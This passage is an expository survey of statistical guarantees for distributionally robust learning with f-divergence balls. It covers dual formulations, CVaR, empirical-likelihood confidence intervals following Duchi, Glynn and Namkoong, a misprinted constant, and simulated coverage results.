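# Statistical guarantees for distributionally robust learning with f-divergence balls

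## The worst-case learning problem and its dual form

Distributionally robust learning fits models for cases where later data may follow a different distribution from the sample. Ordinary learning picks the model with the smallest average loss. The robust method finds each model's highest average loss over a set of distributions around the data, and picks the model for which this is lowest. One reason to use it is that a good average can hide bad performance on a small group. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of speech recognition systems that are inaccurate for people with minority accents.

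Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea of optimizing against the worst distribution in a set to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must choose a stock level knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Most early work also defined the set by fixing a few moments. Sets that contain every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution appeared in the 2010s.

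### Average loss and generalisation

A learning problem has a data point X, drawn from an unknown distribution P, and a model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ(θ; X) measures how badly the model does on X. For a classifier, it might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The goal is to minimise the risk, E_P[ℓ(θ; X)], but it can't be computed because P is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead chooses the θ that minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a sample of n points. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) uses the operations research term for this procedure, sample average approximation.

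In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), a model generalises when its empirical risk and the gap between its empirical and true risk are both small. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this gap to bound how much the true risk of the model ERM picks can exceed that of the best model in the class. Suppose the gap is at most ε for every model in the class. Then the ERM model's true risk is at most ε above its empirical risk. That empirical risk is no larger than the best model's, which is at most ε above the best model's true risk. The ERM model's true risk therefore exceeds the best model's by at most 2ε. The bound on the gap has to hold for all models at once because the sample determines which model ERM picks. Finite-sample theorems for robust learning can follow the same steps with a different risk.

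Three conditions on the loss recur in these proofs:

- A loss is Lipschitz if changing the parameters by some distance changes the loss by at most a constant L times that distance, at every data point.
- The m-th moment of a loss is the average of its m-th power, and it is infinite if very large losses are not rare enough.
- The covering number is how many models one needs so that every model in the class lies within ε of one of them; for a Lipschitz loss with d parameters in a region of diameter D it is at most (1 + DL/ε)^d.

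### Divergence balls and the robust risk

An f-divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from P. It starts from the likelihood ratio w = dQ/dP, the factor by which Q makes a data point more or less likely than P does. These weights are never negative and average 1 under P. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence is

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)].

If Q equals P, every weight is 1 and the divergence is 0. The divergence ball, or ambiguity set, of radius ρ holds every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, and the robust risk is the largest expected loss over the ball:

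R(θ; P) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)] : D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }.

A model with robust risk r has an expected loss of at most r under every distribution in the ball. The plug-in estimator of the robust risk, or of its minimiser, replaces P with the empirical distribution of the sample. Each distribution Q in the ball is then a list of n non-negative weights with average 1, and the robust risk is the largest weighted average of the n losses over the ball. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes this as an adversarial reweighting that depends on the losses, so the worst-case weights change with the model parameters θ.

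The plug-in ball therefore contains only reweightings of the sample, so a kind of case that never occurred in the sample gets probability zero under every Q. Balls in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, do include distributions that put probability on unseen points, though Duchi and Namkoong note that these balls are much harder to compute with. An f-divergence ball could also include such distributions if f(t) grows no faster than a multiple of t, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that the literature often rules this out with an extra condition.

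The most common choice of f is the Cressie–Read family, which has one parameter k:

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

Setting k = 2 gives ½(t − 1)², the chi-square divergence. The limit k = 1 gives t log t − t + 1, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For k > 1 the ball has a simpler description. Since the weights average 1, the terms in kt and k cancel, and the condition D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ becomes

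E_P[w^k] ≤ 1 + k(k − 1)ρ.

The ball caps the k-th moment of the weights. With k = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the mean squared weight may not exceed 1.2. The cap restricts large weights less as k falls towards 1, so Q can put much more probability on rare events.

### From a search over distributions to a search over numbers

The robust risk as it stands requires a search over all distributions in the ball. Its dual form replaces that search with a minimum over two real numbers, λ ≥ 0 and η. Duchi and Namkoong take the result from earlier work by Ben-Tal and others and by Shapiro:

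R(θ; P) = inf over λ, η of { E_P[ λ f*((ℓ(θ; X) − η)/λ) ] + λρ + η }.

Here f*(s), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. The derivation is standard and uses two Lagrange multipliers, λ for the limit on the divergence and η for the condition that the weights average 1. No constraint then links the weights at different data points, so maximizing over each weight separately gives the f* term.

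If the loss is convex in θ, the dual expression is convex in θ, λ and η together, and one minimisation replaces a minimum over models of a maximum over distributions. For KL the best η has a closed form, which leaves only λ:

R(θ; P) = inf over λ of { λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ }.

For Cressie–Read divergences with k > 1 the number that drops out is λ. Write (a)₊ for a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, k* for the conjugate exponent k/(k − 1), and c for (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). Then

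R(θ; P) = inf over η of { c · (E_P[(ℓ(θ; X) − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*) + η }.

Only losses above η contribute to this formula, through the k*-th power of their excess over η. A short argument explains both features. For any weighting in the ball and any η, the weighted average loss equals η plus the weighted average of ℓ − η, because the weights average 1. Since no weight is negative, dropping the points where ℓ is below η can only raise the second term, which becomes the average of w(ℓ − η)₊. Hölder's inequality, which pairs the exponent k with k*, bounds this average by (E[w^k])^(1/k) times (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*). The cap on the weights makes the first factor at most c.

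Every η thus gives an upper bound on the robust risk, and the smallest of these bounds equals the robust risk. At the minimizing η, the worst-case weight on a data point is proportional to (ℓ − η)₊ raised to the power k* − 1. Above η, the weight grows linearly with the excess loss ℓ − η under chi-square (k = 2) and quadratically at k = 1.5. Points with loss below η get no weight in either case.

| k | Divergence | k* | What the robust risk averages |
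|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limit) | KL | infinite | the exponential of the loss |
| 1.5 | Cressie–Read | 3 | the cube of the excess over η |
| 2 | chi-square | 2 | the square of the excess |
| infinity (limit) | a cap on each weight | 1 | the excess itself |

The robust risk is finite only if the loss has a finite k*-th moment or, for KL, a finite exponential moment. For example, a loss that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1 has a finite second moment but an infinite third moment. Its robust risk is finite for the chi-square divergence, where k* = 2, but infinite for any positive radius at k = 1.5, where k* = 3.

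The dual form also explains why ERM theory does not carry over unchanged. For a fixed model, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the true risk. The robust risk, however, is a minimum of ordinary averages over λ and η, and the expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values. The plug-in estimate of the robust risk is therefore either unbiased or too low on average. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bound this bias for several divergences because it also affects algorithms that estimate the robust risk from small batches of data.

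### Conditional value-at-risk as a limiting ball

Let k grow without bound, and let the radius grow with it so that c stays at 1/α for some fraction α. (With a fixed radius c would fall to 1 and the ball would shrink to its centre.) The cap on the k-th moment of the weights turns into a cap on the weights themselves: no data point may count for more than 1/α times its original probability. Duchi and Namkoong express this as a divergence ball whose f is 0 between 0 and 1/α and infinite beyond. The conjugate exponent is 1, and the dual form becomes

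CVaR(θ) = inf over η of { E_P[(ℓ(θ; X) − η)₊]/α + η }.

This is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, long familiar in finance. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (2020) covers CVaR and the finite values of k with a single formula. According to *DORO* (2021), CVaR and chi-square are the two most widely used members of the family.

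The ball can also be described in terms of subpopulations, since a distribution Q satisfies the cap exactly when P is a mixture in which Q has weight at least α. CVaR is then the expected loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the population, and that subpopulation need not be known in advance. Duchi and Namkoong work this out for a population made of several groups, each with its own mean plus Gaussian noise, where the task is to choose one point close to the data in squared distance. At α = 1 the solution is the overall mean. As α falls to 0, it moves to the point that minimizes the greatest distance to any group mean, although the method uses no group labels.

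In other problems, the same model minimises both the average loss and the robust risk. Suppose that, for every threshold, the loss is no more likely to exceed it under one θ than under any other. That θ then minimises the robust risk for every f-divergence. Linear regression is such a case when the linear model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Even then, the robust estimate from a finite sample may be less precise than the least-squares estimate.

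### A loss with two values

Let the loss be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, as for a classifier with error rate p. A distribution in the ball is then a single number, the new probability q. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, writes the worst case for a general divergence as the largest q with

p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

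With f(t) = ½(t − 1)² the left side simplifies to (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so the worst-case probability is

q = p + √(2ρp(1 − p)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 this is 0.1 + √0.018, or about 0.234. A ball of that radius allows the error rate to more than double. The weight on an error is 2.34 and the weight on a correct answer 0.85.

The dual gives the same value, with its minimum at η ≈ −0.57. This η is below both possible losses, so every case still contributes to the dual objective at this radius. The threshold excludes cases only once the ball is large enough to move all probability onto errors, which for p = 0.1 happens at ρ = 4.5.

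The p(1 − p) under the square root is the variance of the loss, and the variance appears there for other losses too. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that a chi-square ball of radius r around a sample can raise the mean loss by at most √(2r × variance). The bound is exact as long as the weights that attain it are all non-negative, which holds in the example for every radius up to 4.5.

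The worst-case error rate increases most, relative to the original rate, when errors are rare. With p = 0.001 and the same ρ = 0.1, q is about 0.015, fifteen times the original rate. Samples also provide the least information about rare errors. Even at p = 0.1, a sample of ten points contains no errors with probability 0.9^10, about 0.35, and the plug-in estimate is then 0 when the true worst case is 0.234.

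### Shrinking and fixed radius

Two lines of research use the formulas above with different kinds of radii, and Duchi and Namkoong distinguish them by what the modeller wants to know.

When the radius shrinks as ρ/n, the theorems compare the plug-in estimate with the ordinary risk, which is the expected loss under the true distribution P. The ball allows for the chance difference between the sample and P, which gets smaller as n grows. Duchi and colleagues, for example, choose ρ so that an interval built from such balls contains the smallest achievable risk with a prescribed probability.

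With a fixed radius ρ, the question is instead how well the model will do if the population itself changes. The target is the robust risk under P, which stays above the ordinary risk even with unlimited data, unless the loss is constant. The theorems concern how fast the plug-in estimate approaches that target. For k below 2, the worst-case rate is slower than the usual 1/√n.

For the two-valued loss with an observed error rate of 0.1, a shrinking radius of 2/n gives a worst-case rate of about 0.119 at n = 1,000 and about 0.102 at n = 100,000. A fixed radius of 0.1 gives 0.234 at both sample sizes. A confidence interval from the shrinking ball is not evidence about performance on a shifted population, and a convergence rate for the fixed ball does not give a sharp confidence interval for the ordinary risk.

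### The scale of f

Radii from different papers can be compared only after checking how each paper scales f. Doubling f doubles every divergence, so the same radius ρ gives a smaller ball. For small balls, only the second derivative f''(1) matters, because a smooth f is close to a parabola near t = 1, up to a linear term that averages to zero.

Duchi and colleagues set f''(1) = 2, which makes chi-square (t − 1)². Most other authors, including Levy and colleagues, use ½(t − 1)², which has f''(1) = 1. Every Cressie–Read divergence in the form given above also has f''(1) = 1. Kuhn and colleagues use both conventions in a single list of divergences, where Pearson's chi-square is (t − 1)² and the Cressie–Read entry at k = 2 is half of that.

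This difference also affects the results. For a ball of radius ρ/n, the increase in mean loss is about √(ρ × variance/n) in the 2016 paper with Glynn and √(2ρ × variance/n) in Duchi and Namkoong's paper of the same year. The two are equal when the first ρ is twice the second. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) includes the factor explicitly in its radius, which is f''(1)/(2n) times a quantile of the chi-square distribution. For a 95% level and one degree of freedom, that quantile is 3.84, so the radius is 3.84/n on the first paper's scale and 1.92/n on the second's. In the two-valued example, reading ρ = 0.1 on the wrong scale gives a worst-case error rate of 0.195 instead of 0.234.

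## Confidence intervals from shrinking balls: Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016 to 2021

When the ball's radius is ρ/n, only ρ has to be chosen. Statisticians had a rule for this long before anyone used such balls for learning. If ρ is 3.84, the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, then the smallest and largest averages over distributions in the ball are the endpoints of a 95% confidence interval for a mean. Duchi and colleagues proved that the same ρ also gives a 95% confidence interval for the lowest risk that any model in a class can achieve. Their theorem is asymptotic, so coverage tends to 95% as n grows, but in some of their simulations it does so very slowly.

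### Empirical likelihood

The rule comes from empirical likelihood, a method Art Owen developed in papers from 1988 and 1990. The method gives the i-th of n observations the probability wᵢ/n, where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and average 1. The likelihood of the sample is the product of these probabilities, and it is largest when every weight is 1. Dividing the likelihood by this maximum gives the product of the weights. The test of a candidate mean μ uses R(μ), the largest such product among all weightings that give the observations a weighted average of μ. If μ is far from the sample mean, the weights must be uneven, so R(μ) is small.

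Owen proved that −2 log R at the true mean converges in distribution to a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. He assumed only that the observations are independent with finite, nonzero variance. The values of μ with −2 log R(μ) ≤ 3.84 therefore form an interval whose coverage tends to 95%. Constructing this interval requires no parametric family or separate variance estimate.

That interval already comes from a divergence ball. The quantity −2 log R is the smallest value of −2 Σ log wᵢ, and this sum is n times the f-divergence of the weighted sample from the unweighted one, with f(t) = −2 log t. (Adding 2t − 2 gives f zero slope at t = 1 and leaves every divergence unchanged, because the weights average 1.) Requiring −2 Σ log wᵢ ≤ 3.84 is therefore the same as requiring a divergence of at most 3.84/n. This divergence is twice KL with the arguments reversed, also known as Burg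 entropy. The same construction works for the mean of a vector, with degrees of freedom equal to the rank of the covariance matrix.

### Covering the distribution or covering the mean

Ben-Tal and co-authors, working in robust optimization, used similar balls in 2013 but chose the radius differently. For an X that can take only m values, they made the ball large enough to contain the true distribution P with 95% probability. Whenever the ball contains P, every model's expected loss under P lies between its smallest and largest expected losses over the ball. This requires a larger quantile because m probabilities that sum to 1 leave m − 1 free, so the chi-square distribution has m − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten values, its 95% quantile is 16.9.

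Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured how far this rule overshoots. The test used the expected loss of a newsvendor who orders 30 units, with demand drawn from an exponential distribution of mean 20 and rounded to a grid. Over 1,000 samples of size 30, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 99.6% of the time with five grid values and every time with ten or more. With the one-degree quantile, coverage was between 94% and 96% on every grid. The rule overshoots because its ball is large enough to cover all m − 1 probabilities at once, when the interval only has to cover the expected loss. With ten grid values, the interval is about 2.1 times (√(16.9/3.84)) as wide as necessary.

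One objection to the smaller ball is that it often fails to contain P. For continuous data it never contains P, because every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the n observed points, and P gives those points probability zero. Some authors concluded that the ball must be centred on a smoothed density estimate, which requires choosing a bandwidth and solving a hard estimation problem to set the radius.

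Lam showed that the interval asymptotically has the right coverage even though the ball has zero probability of containing P. The interval contains the true expected loss exactly when some Q in the ball has the same expected loss as P, and Q may otherwise differ from P. By Owen's theorem, the probability that such a Q exists tends to 95%. With continuous exponential demand in the newsvendor problem, coverage was 91.9% at n = 20 and 94.4% at n = 80.

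Unlike a ball that contains P, the smaller ball does not guarantee valid bounds for all models at once, because a Q that matches P on one model's loss may not match it on another's. Someone who picks the model after seeing the data needs bounds that hold for all of them. Lam gets these by replacing 3.84 with the 95% quantile of the maximum, over all models, of a squared Gaussian process with the same correlations as the models' losses. This quantile exceeds 3.84 by an amount that depends on how differently the models' losses vary. For bounded losses, each model's margin is still proportional to its own standard deviation, up to terms of order 1/n.

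Lam and Zhou (2016), in *The Empirical Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Uncertainty in Sample Average Approximation*, constructed a confidence interval for the lowest achievable risk instead. At an unconstrained optimum, the gradient of the expected loss is zero, which gives d equations for a model with d parameters. The value of the risk gives one more. They therefore applied Owen's theorem to d + 1 averages and used the chi-squared quantile with d + 1 degrees of freedom. Coverage is then at least 95% in the limit, even if several models tie for the optimum. But the loss must be differentiable, and a zero gradient must identify the optimum both under P and under nearby distributions. Smooth convex problems without constraints usually meet these conditions.

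With 20 parameters the quantile is 32.7, which makes the interval nearly three times as wide as one based on 3.84. Even with a single parameter, the intervals were somewhat too wide. Lam and Zhou estimated the smallest value of E[(θ − X)²] for a standard normal X. At n = 100 their intervals had an average width of 0.77 and covered the truth in 99 of 100 runs, while ordinary normal intervals had an average width of 0.52 and covered it in 84. At n = 10 both methods covered the truth too rarely, in 79 and 72 runs respectively.

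### The interval for the lowest achievable risk

Write T(P) for the lowest achievable risk, the minimum over θ of E_P[ℓ(θ; X)], and Pₙ for the empirical distribution of the sample. Duchi and colleagues take the worst and best optimal values over the ball as endpoints:

u = min over θ of max { E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)] : D_f(Q‖Pₙ) ≤ ρ/n },

l = min over θ of min { E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)] : D_f(Q‖Pₙ) ≤ ρ/n }.

If exactly one model attains T(P), and the loss meets conditions given below, the probability that l ≤ T(P) ≤ u tends to the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom is at most ρ. For ρ = 3.84 that is 95%. The result holds for every divergence whose f is three times differentiable near t = 1 and scaled so that f''(1) = 2. The behavior of f near t = 0 doesn't matter, so the result covers the empirical-likelihood f, which goes to infinity there.

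| Source | Target of the guarantee | ρ for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tal and co-authors | the whole distribution, on m values | 16.9 for m = 10 |
| Lam | the expected loss of every model at once | above 3.84, depending on the models |
| Lam and Zhou | the lowest achievable risk, ties allowed | 32.7 for 20 parameters |
| Duchi and colleagues | the lowest achievable risk, no ties | 3.84 |

The upper endpoint is the optimal value of the robust learning problem, so fitting a robust model with this radius also computes it. The lower endpoint is harder to compute because the joint minimisation over θ and Q is not convex in general. Duchi and colleagues therefore fix θ at the ERM solution and minimise over Q alone. When the optimum is unique, the resulting interval has the same limiting coverage as with joint minimisation.

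The interval's width shrinks as 1/√n whatever the dimension of the data. For Wasserstein balls, Esfahani and Kuhn had proved finite-sample guarantees with a rate of n^(−1/d) for data in d dimensions. They chose the radius so that the ball would contain P, which requires a much larger radius in high dimensions.

### Why the width is a standard error

The whole theory rests on one expansion: the worst-case mean over the ball equals the sample mean plus √(ρ × variance/n), plus smaller terms. For f(t) = (t − 1)² the square root is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound mentioned earlier, and its derivation takes a few lines. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the losses of a fixed model, with mean z̄ and variance s² (dividing by n). The ball condition is Σ(wᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ. Since the weights average 1, reweighting changes the mean by

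(1/n) Σ wᵢzᵢ − z̄ = (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1)(zᵢ − z̄).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most (1/n) · √(Σ(wᵢ − 1)²) · √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²). The first root is at most √ρ and the second is s√n, so the change is at most √(ρs²/n).

Equality requires weights that are linear in the losses:

wᵢ = 1 + √(ρ/n) · (zᵢ − z̄)/s.

These weights average 1 and use the full radius, but they belong to the ball only if none is negative. The worst-case formula is therefore exact when the smallest loss is at most s√(n/ρ) below the mean. The same argument with signs reversed shows that the best-case formula is exact when the largest loss is at most s√(n/ρ) above the mean. When either condition fails, some weights for that endpoint are zero, and the true endpoint is closer to the mean than the formula's value.

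Suppose there are 100 losses, ten equal to 1 and the rest 0, and ρ = 3.84. The mean is 0.1, the variance is 0.09, and √(0.0384 × 0.09) is about 0.059, so the interval runs from about 0.041 to 0.159. At the upper end each error has weight 1.59 and each correct answer 0.93, and at the lower end the weights are 0.41 and 1.07. All four weights are positive, so both endpoints are exact. Since √3.84 is about 1.96, this is also the textbook normal interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

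With one error in 100, the normal interval runs from −0.010 to 0.030, even though an error rate can't be negative. The ball's interval has a lower endpoint of 0, because the weight on the error can't fall below zero. An interval from a ball never extends beyond the range of the losses, which Duchi and colleagues point out is an advantage when losses are non-negative.

For a general f, the proof bounds f from both sides near t = 1 by parabolas that are slightly steeper and slightly flatter than (t − 1)². These bounds are enough if all the extreme weights are close to 1. The formula for wᵢ shows when that happens: the largest deviation from the mean, divided by s√n, must be small. If the loss has a finite second moment, the largest of n losses grows more slowly than √n, so the ratio tends to zero with probability one. The worst case is then

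z̄ + √(ρs²/n) + εₙ/√n, where εₙ tends to zero.

The true mean lies between the two endpoints when the sample mean is off by no more than √ρ standard errors, up to a vanishing term. By the central limit theorem, the probability of this tends to the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −√ρ and √ρ. Lam proved a similar expansion for empirical likelihood at about the same time, with convergence in probability, while Duchi and colleagues obtained convergence with probability one for all smooth divergences.

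So the choice of f makes no difference to first order, though its effect is still visible at n = 100. For ten errors in 100, the empirical-likelihood ball with the same ρ gives an interval of about 0.051 to 0.169, roughly 0.01 higher at both ends than the chi-square interval. For 1,000 errors in 10,000, the shift is about 0.0001, compared with a half-width of 0.006.

### From the risk of one model to the lowest risk

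The expansion so far applies to a single model fixed in advance. The endpoints u and l involve a minimum over θ, so, as with ERM, the error must be small for all models at once.

Duchi and colleagues address this with a uniform version of the expansion, in which √n times the largest error over all θ tends to zero in probability. They assume that the models' losses form a Donsker class, meaning that the central limit theorem holds for all of them jointly and the scaled errors of the sample means converge to a Gaussian process indexed by θ. The expansion for fixed θ covers any finite set of models. To extend it to the rest, they show that models with similar losses have similar errors, even after reweighting. This again follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. Because Σ(wᵢ − 1)² stays below a constant over the whole ball, reweighting changes the difference between two models' average losses by at most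 a constant times the root-mean-square difference between their losses, divided by √n.

The other ingredient is a derivative of T with respect to the distribution. If P changes to P + tH for a small step t, where H adds probability in some places and removes it in others, the optimal value changes at the rate

min over optimal θ of ∫ ℓ(θ; x) dH(x).

This is a version of Danskin's theorem on the derivative of a minimum. If there is a single optimal model θ*, there is no minimum to take and the rate is linear in H. T is then Hadamard differentiable, meaning that the linear approximation also holds when the direction H varies slightly as t shrinks. This is enough to derive a central limit theorem for T(Pₙ) from one for Pₙ. Fréchet differentiability is a stronger condition and is too strict for constrained problems.

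To first order, then, the lowest risk behaves like the mean loss of the one model θ*. The model's parameters add no degrees of freedom, and this is why 3.84 replaces the 32.7 of the gradient-based approach. Squared error shows the mechanism. If ℓ(θ; X) = (θ − X)², the optimal θ is the mean μ and T is the variance of X. Under another distribution Q with mean μ_Q,

T(Q) = E_Q[(X − μ)²] − (μ_Q − μ)².

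The first term is the expected loss of the old optimum under Q, and the second is the gain from moving θ to the new mean. For Q in the ball, μ_Q − μ is of order 1/√n, so the gain is of order 1/n and becomes negligible relative to the width of the interval as n grows. The last step of the proof shows that the corresponding remainder is negligible uniformly over all Q in the ball.

### What each condition does

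The parameter set must be compact, and the loss must be Lipschitz in θ with a constant M(X) that may vary with X but has a finite second moment. The loss of at least one model θ₀ in the set must also have a finite second moment. Every model's loss is then at most the loss of θ₀ plus M(X) times the diameter of the set, and this shared bound has a finite second moment. These assumptions make the losses a Donsker class. The expansion also holds for Donsker classes that are not Lipschitz, provided a single square-integrable function bounds all the losses.

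If the second moment is infinite, the argument fails at its first step because the central limit theorem with its 1/√n scale no longer applies. The sample variance doesn't converge, and a single observation can dominate the sum. An unbounded parameter set is a milder problem. It makes the common bound infinite, so the proof fails, but the conclusion may still hold. In the paper's CVaR simulations, θ ranges over the whole real line, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them.

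If the optimum is unique, the derivative of T is linear. The general theorem also requires the loss to have positive variance at that optimum, because otherwise the standard error is zero and there is nothing to calibrate.

Consistency requires much weaker assumptions. It means that the robust optimal value tends to T(P) and the robust solutions approach the set of optimal models. Duchi and colleagues prove this when the parameter set is compact, the loss is continuous in θ, and a common bound Z(X) on the losses has a finite moment of order 1 + ε for some ε > 0. There can be more than one optimal model. The result covers a loss that exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5), even though its variance is infinite and the interval theorem does not apply. For convex losses, a separate theorem drops the compactness assumption, since convexity keeps the risk high far from the optimum.

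ERM requires only a finite first moment for the same conclusion, and the extra ε seems to be there only to make the proof easier. By Cauchy–Schwarz, reweighting within the ball shifts any model's average loss by at most a constant times √(ΣZᵢ²)/n. If Z has a finite mean, the largest of n values grows more slowly than n, so ΣZᵢ² grows more slowly than n² and the shift goes to zero even without the extra ε.

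### Ties, one-sided bounds and dependent data

When several models attain the lowest risk, the derivative of T is a minimum over those models, so it is no longer linear. The coverage still has a limit, which for the upper endpoint is the probability that G(θ) + √(ρ × variance of ℓ(θ; X)) is non-negative at every optimal θ, where G is the Gaussian limit of the scaled sampling errors. Duchi and colleagues concede that this probability is hard to evaluate. It also depends on which models tie, which nobody knows in advance.

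Ties can reduce coverage substantially. Suppose ten models tie and their losses are uncorrelated with equal variances. The upper endpoint stays above T(P) only if none of the ten sample means falls more than 1.96 standard errors below its expectation, which happens with probability 0.975^10, or about 78%. The lower endpoint almost never exceeds T(P) here, so the interval's coverage is also about 78%. Exact ties may be rare in practice, but near-ties among many dissimilar models should have a similar effect at moderate n.

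Often we only need an upper bound on the best achievable risk. When the optimum is unique, each endpoint of the 95% interval fails 2.5% of the time in the limit. For an upper bound that fails 5% of the time, ρ can therefore drop to 2.71, the 90% quantile. In the example with ten errors in 100, this lowers the upper bound from 0.159 to 0.149.

When data come from a Markov chain, where each observation depends on the one before, the interval can have the wrong coverage. Its width reflects the variance of a single loss, but the error of the sample mean also depends on the covariances between losses at different times. If σ² is the variance plus twice the sum of these covariances, the limiting coverage is the probability that a chi-square variable is at most ρ × variance/σ². For independent data, variance/σ² is 1 and the limit is pivotal, meaning it contains no unknown quantities. With dependence,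 the ratio stays in the limit. If the correlation between losses halves with each step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), σ² is three times the variance, and a nominal 95% interval has a limiting coverage of only 74%.

The theorem for chains also has stronger conditions. The Lipschitz constant and the loss need finite moments of order 2r for some r > 1, and the chain's dependence on its past must decay fast enough. The decay must be faster when r is close to 1. Geometric decay is fast enough for every r.

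To restore exact coverage, Duchi and colleagues split the data into a fixed number m of consecutive blocks and compute an upper endpoint for each. They average these endpoints, subtract the widening that the ball causes, and estimate the remaining error from the spread between blocks, using Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom as the reference. The method does not estimate the covariances, but each block has only n/m observations.

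### A misprinted constant

Anyone who implements these intervals with a Cressie–Read divergence should check the constants, because both versions of the paper contain a slip. The scale f''(1) = 2 requires

f_k(t) = 2(t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

The preprint defines f with the factor 1/(2k(k − 1)) in place of 2/(k(k − 1)), which gives f''(1) = ½. But the convex conjugate printed on the same line matches the version with f''(1) = 2, as does the preprint's dual formula, where the factor in front of the expectation is (1 + k(k − 1)ρ/(2n))^(1/k).

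The 2021 journal version corrects f_k but changes the dual factor to (1 + 2k(k − 1)ρ/n)^(1/k), which matches the earlier, incorrect scaling of f_k. The corrected f_k goes with the preprint's factor instead. For k = 2, the journal's factor is equivalent to a radius of 4ρ/n, which doubles the margin. In the example with ten errors in 100, this would raise the upper endpoint from 0.159 to 0.218.

Both versions also say that the simulations used ½(t − 1)², whose second derivative is 1. With this function and ρ = 3.84, the intervals would extend 2.77 standard errors on each side of the estimate and cover the true value about 99.4% of the time in large samples. The reported coverages settle near 95%, so the computations presumably used (t − 1)² or a correspondingly smaller radius.

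### Coverage in simulations

Duchi and colleagues compared their confidence intervals with normal ones on three kinds of problem, with 1,250 runs at each sample size. If the true coverage is 95%, the estimated coverage has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The portfolio problem allocates money among 20 assets with normally distributed returns. The newsvendor problem sets stock levels for 20 items. The third problem estimates the CVaR of a single variable, once for a mixture of normal distributions and twice for heavy-tailed mixtures, where the probability of a deviation larger than t falls as t^(−a).

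Coverage in percent, robust interval first and normal interval second:

| Problem | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 75.2 / 89.2 | 91.0 / 93.8 | 95.3 / 95.2 | 96.4 / 95.5 | – |
| Newsvendor | 30.1 / 91.4 | 77.7 / 85.6 | 92.8 / 94.3 | 94.7 / 94.9 | – |
| CVaR, normal mixture | 91.8 / 95.0 | 94.2 / 94.4 | 94.6 / 94.7 | 94.4 / 94.4 | – |
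| CVaR, a = 3 | 29.0 / 100 | 46.3 / 100 | 53.1 / 98.5 | 66.9 / 94.7 | 94.2 / 94.3 |
| CVaR, a = 5 | 35.4 / 100 | 55.7 / 99.9 | 58.6 / 97.3 | 69.4 / 96.1 | 95.1 / 95.2 |

The robust intervals reach 95% coverage in large samples, consistent with the theorem. In small samples, their coverage is lower than that of the normal intervals on every problem, and with 20 parameters and 20 observations it is far too low.

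Part of the reason is that the lowest empirical risk is too low on average, since ERM picks the model that happens to look best on the sample. The normal interval starts from this optimistic value and adds 1.96 standard errors. The robust upper endpoint is usually lower than the normal one because it minimises the worst-case risk over all θ. It therefore can't exceed the worst-case risk of the ERM model, which equals the normal upper bound up to smaller terms. Duchi and colleagues present the tighter interval as an advantage but acknowledge that it leads to undercoverage in small samples.

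The heavy-tailed results are harder to explain. Both distributions have finite variance, so they meet the conditions apart from the unbounded parameter set, yet coverage is still below 70% at n = 10,000. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong attribute this to remaining optimism in the upper endpoint. The expansion suggests a further cause for a = 3. It is accurate only when the largest loss is small relative to √n, and here the largest loss grows like n^(1/3). The ratio therefore falls only as n^(−1/6), from about 0.46 at n = 100 to 0.15 at n = 100,000. But for a = 5 the ratio falls much faster, as n^(−0.3), and coverage is hardly better, so the slow decay can't fully explain the low coverage. A finite second moment guarantees the limit but doesn't determine how large n must be for the limit to be a good approximation.

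One possible repair is a Bartlett correction, which rescales the chi-square threshold to remove the leading error in coverage. Statisticians have proved that it works for empirical likelihood with smooth functions of means. In 2021, Duchi and colleagues listed as an open question whether it works for general functionals such as the lowest achievable risk. The alternative is an upper bound that Duchi and Namkoong derived for the chi-square ball, which holds at every sample size. Its constants grow with the complexity of the model class, so it is too conservative to give exact 95% coverage.

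## Penalising variance with a convex objective: finite-sample bounds, 2016 to 2019

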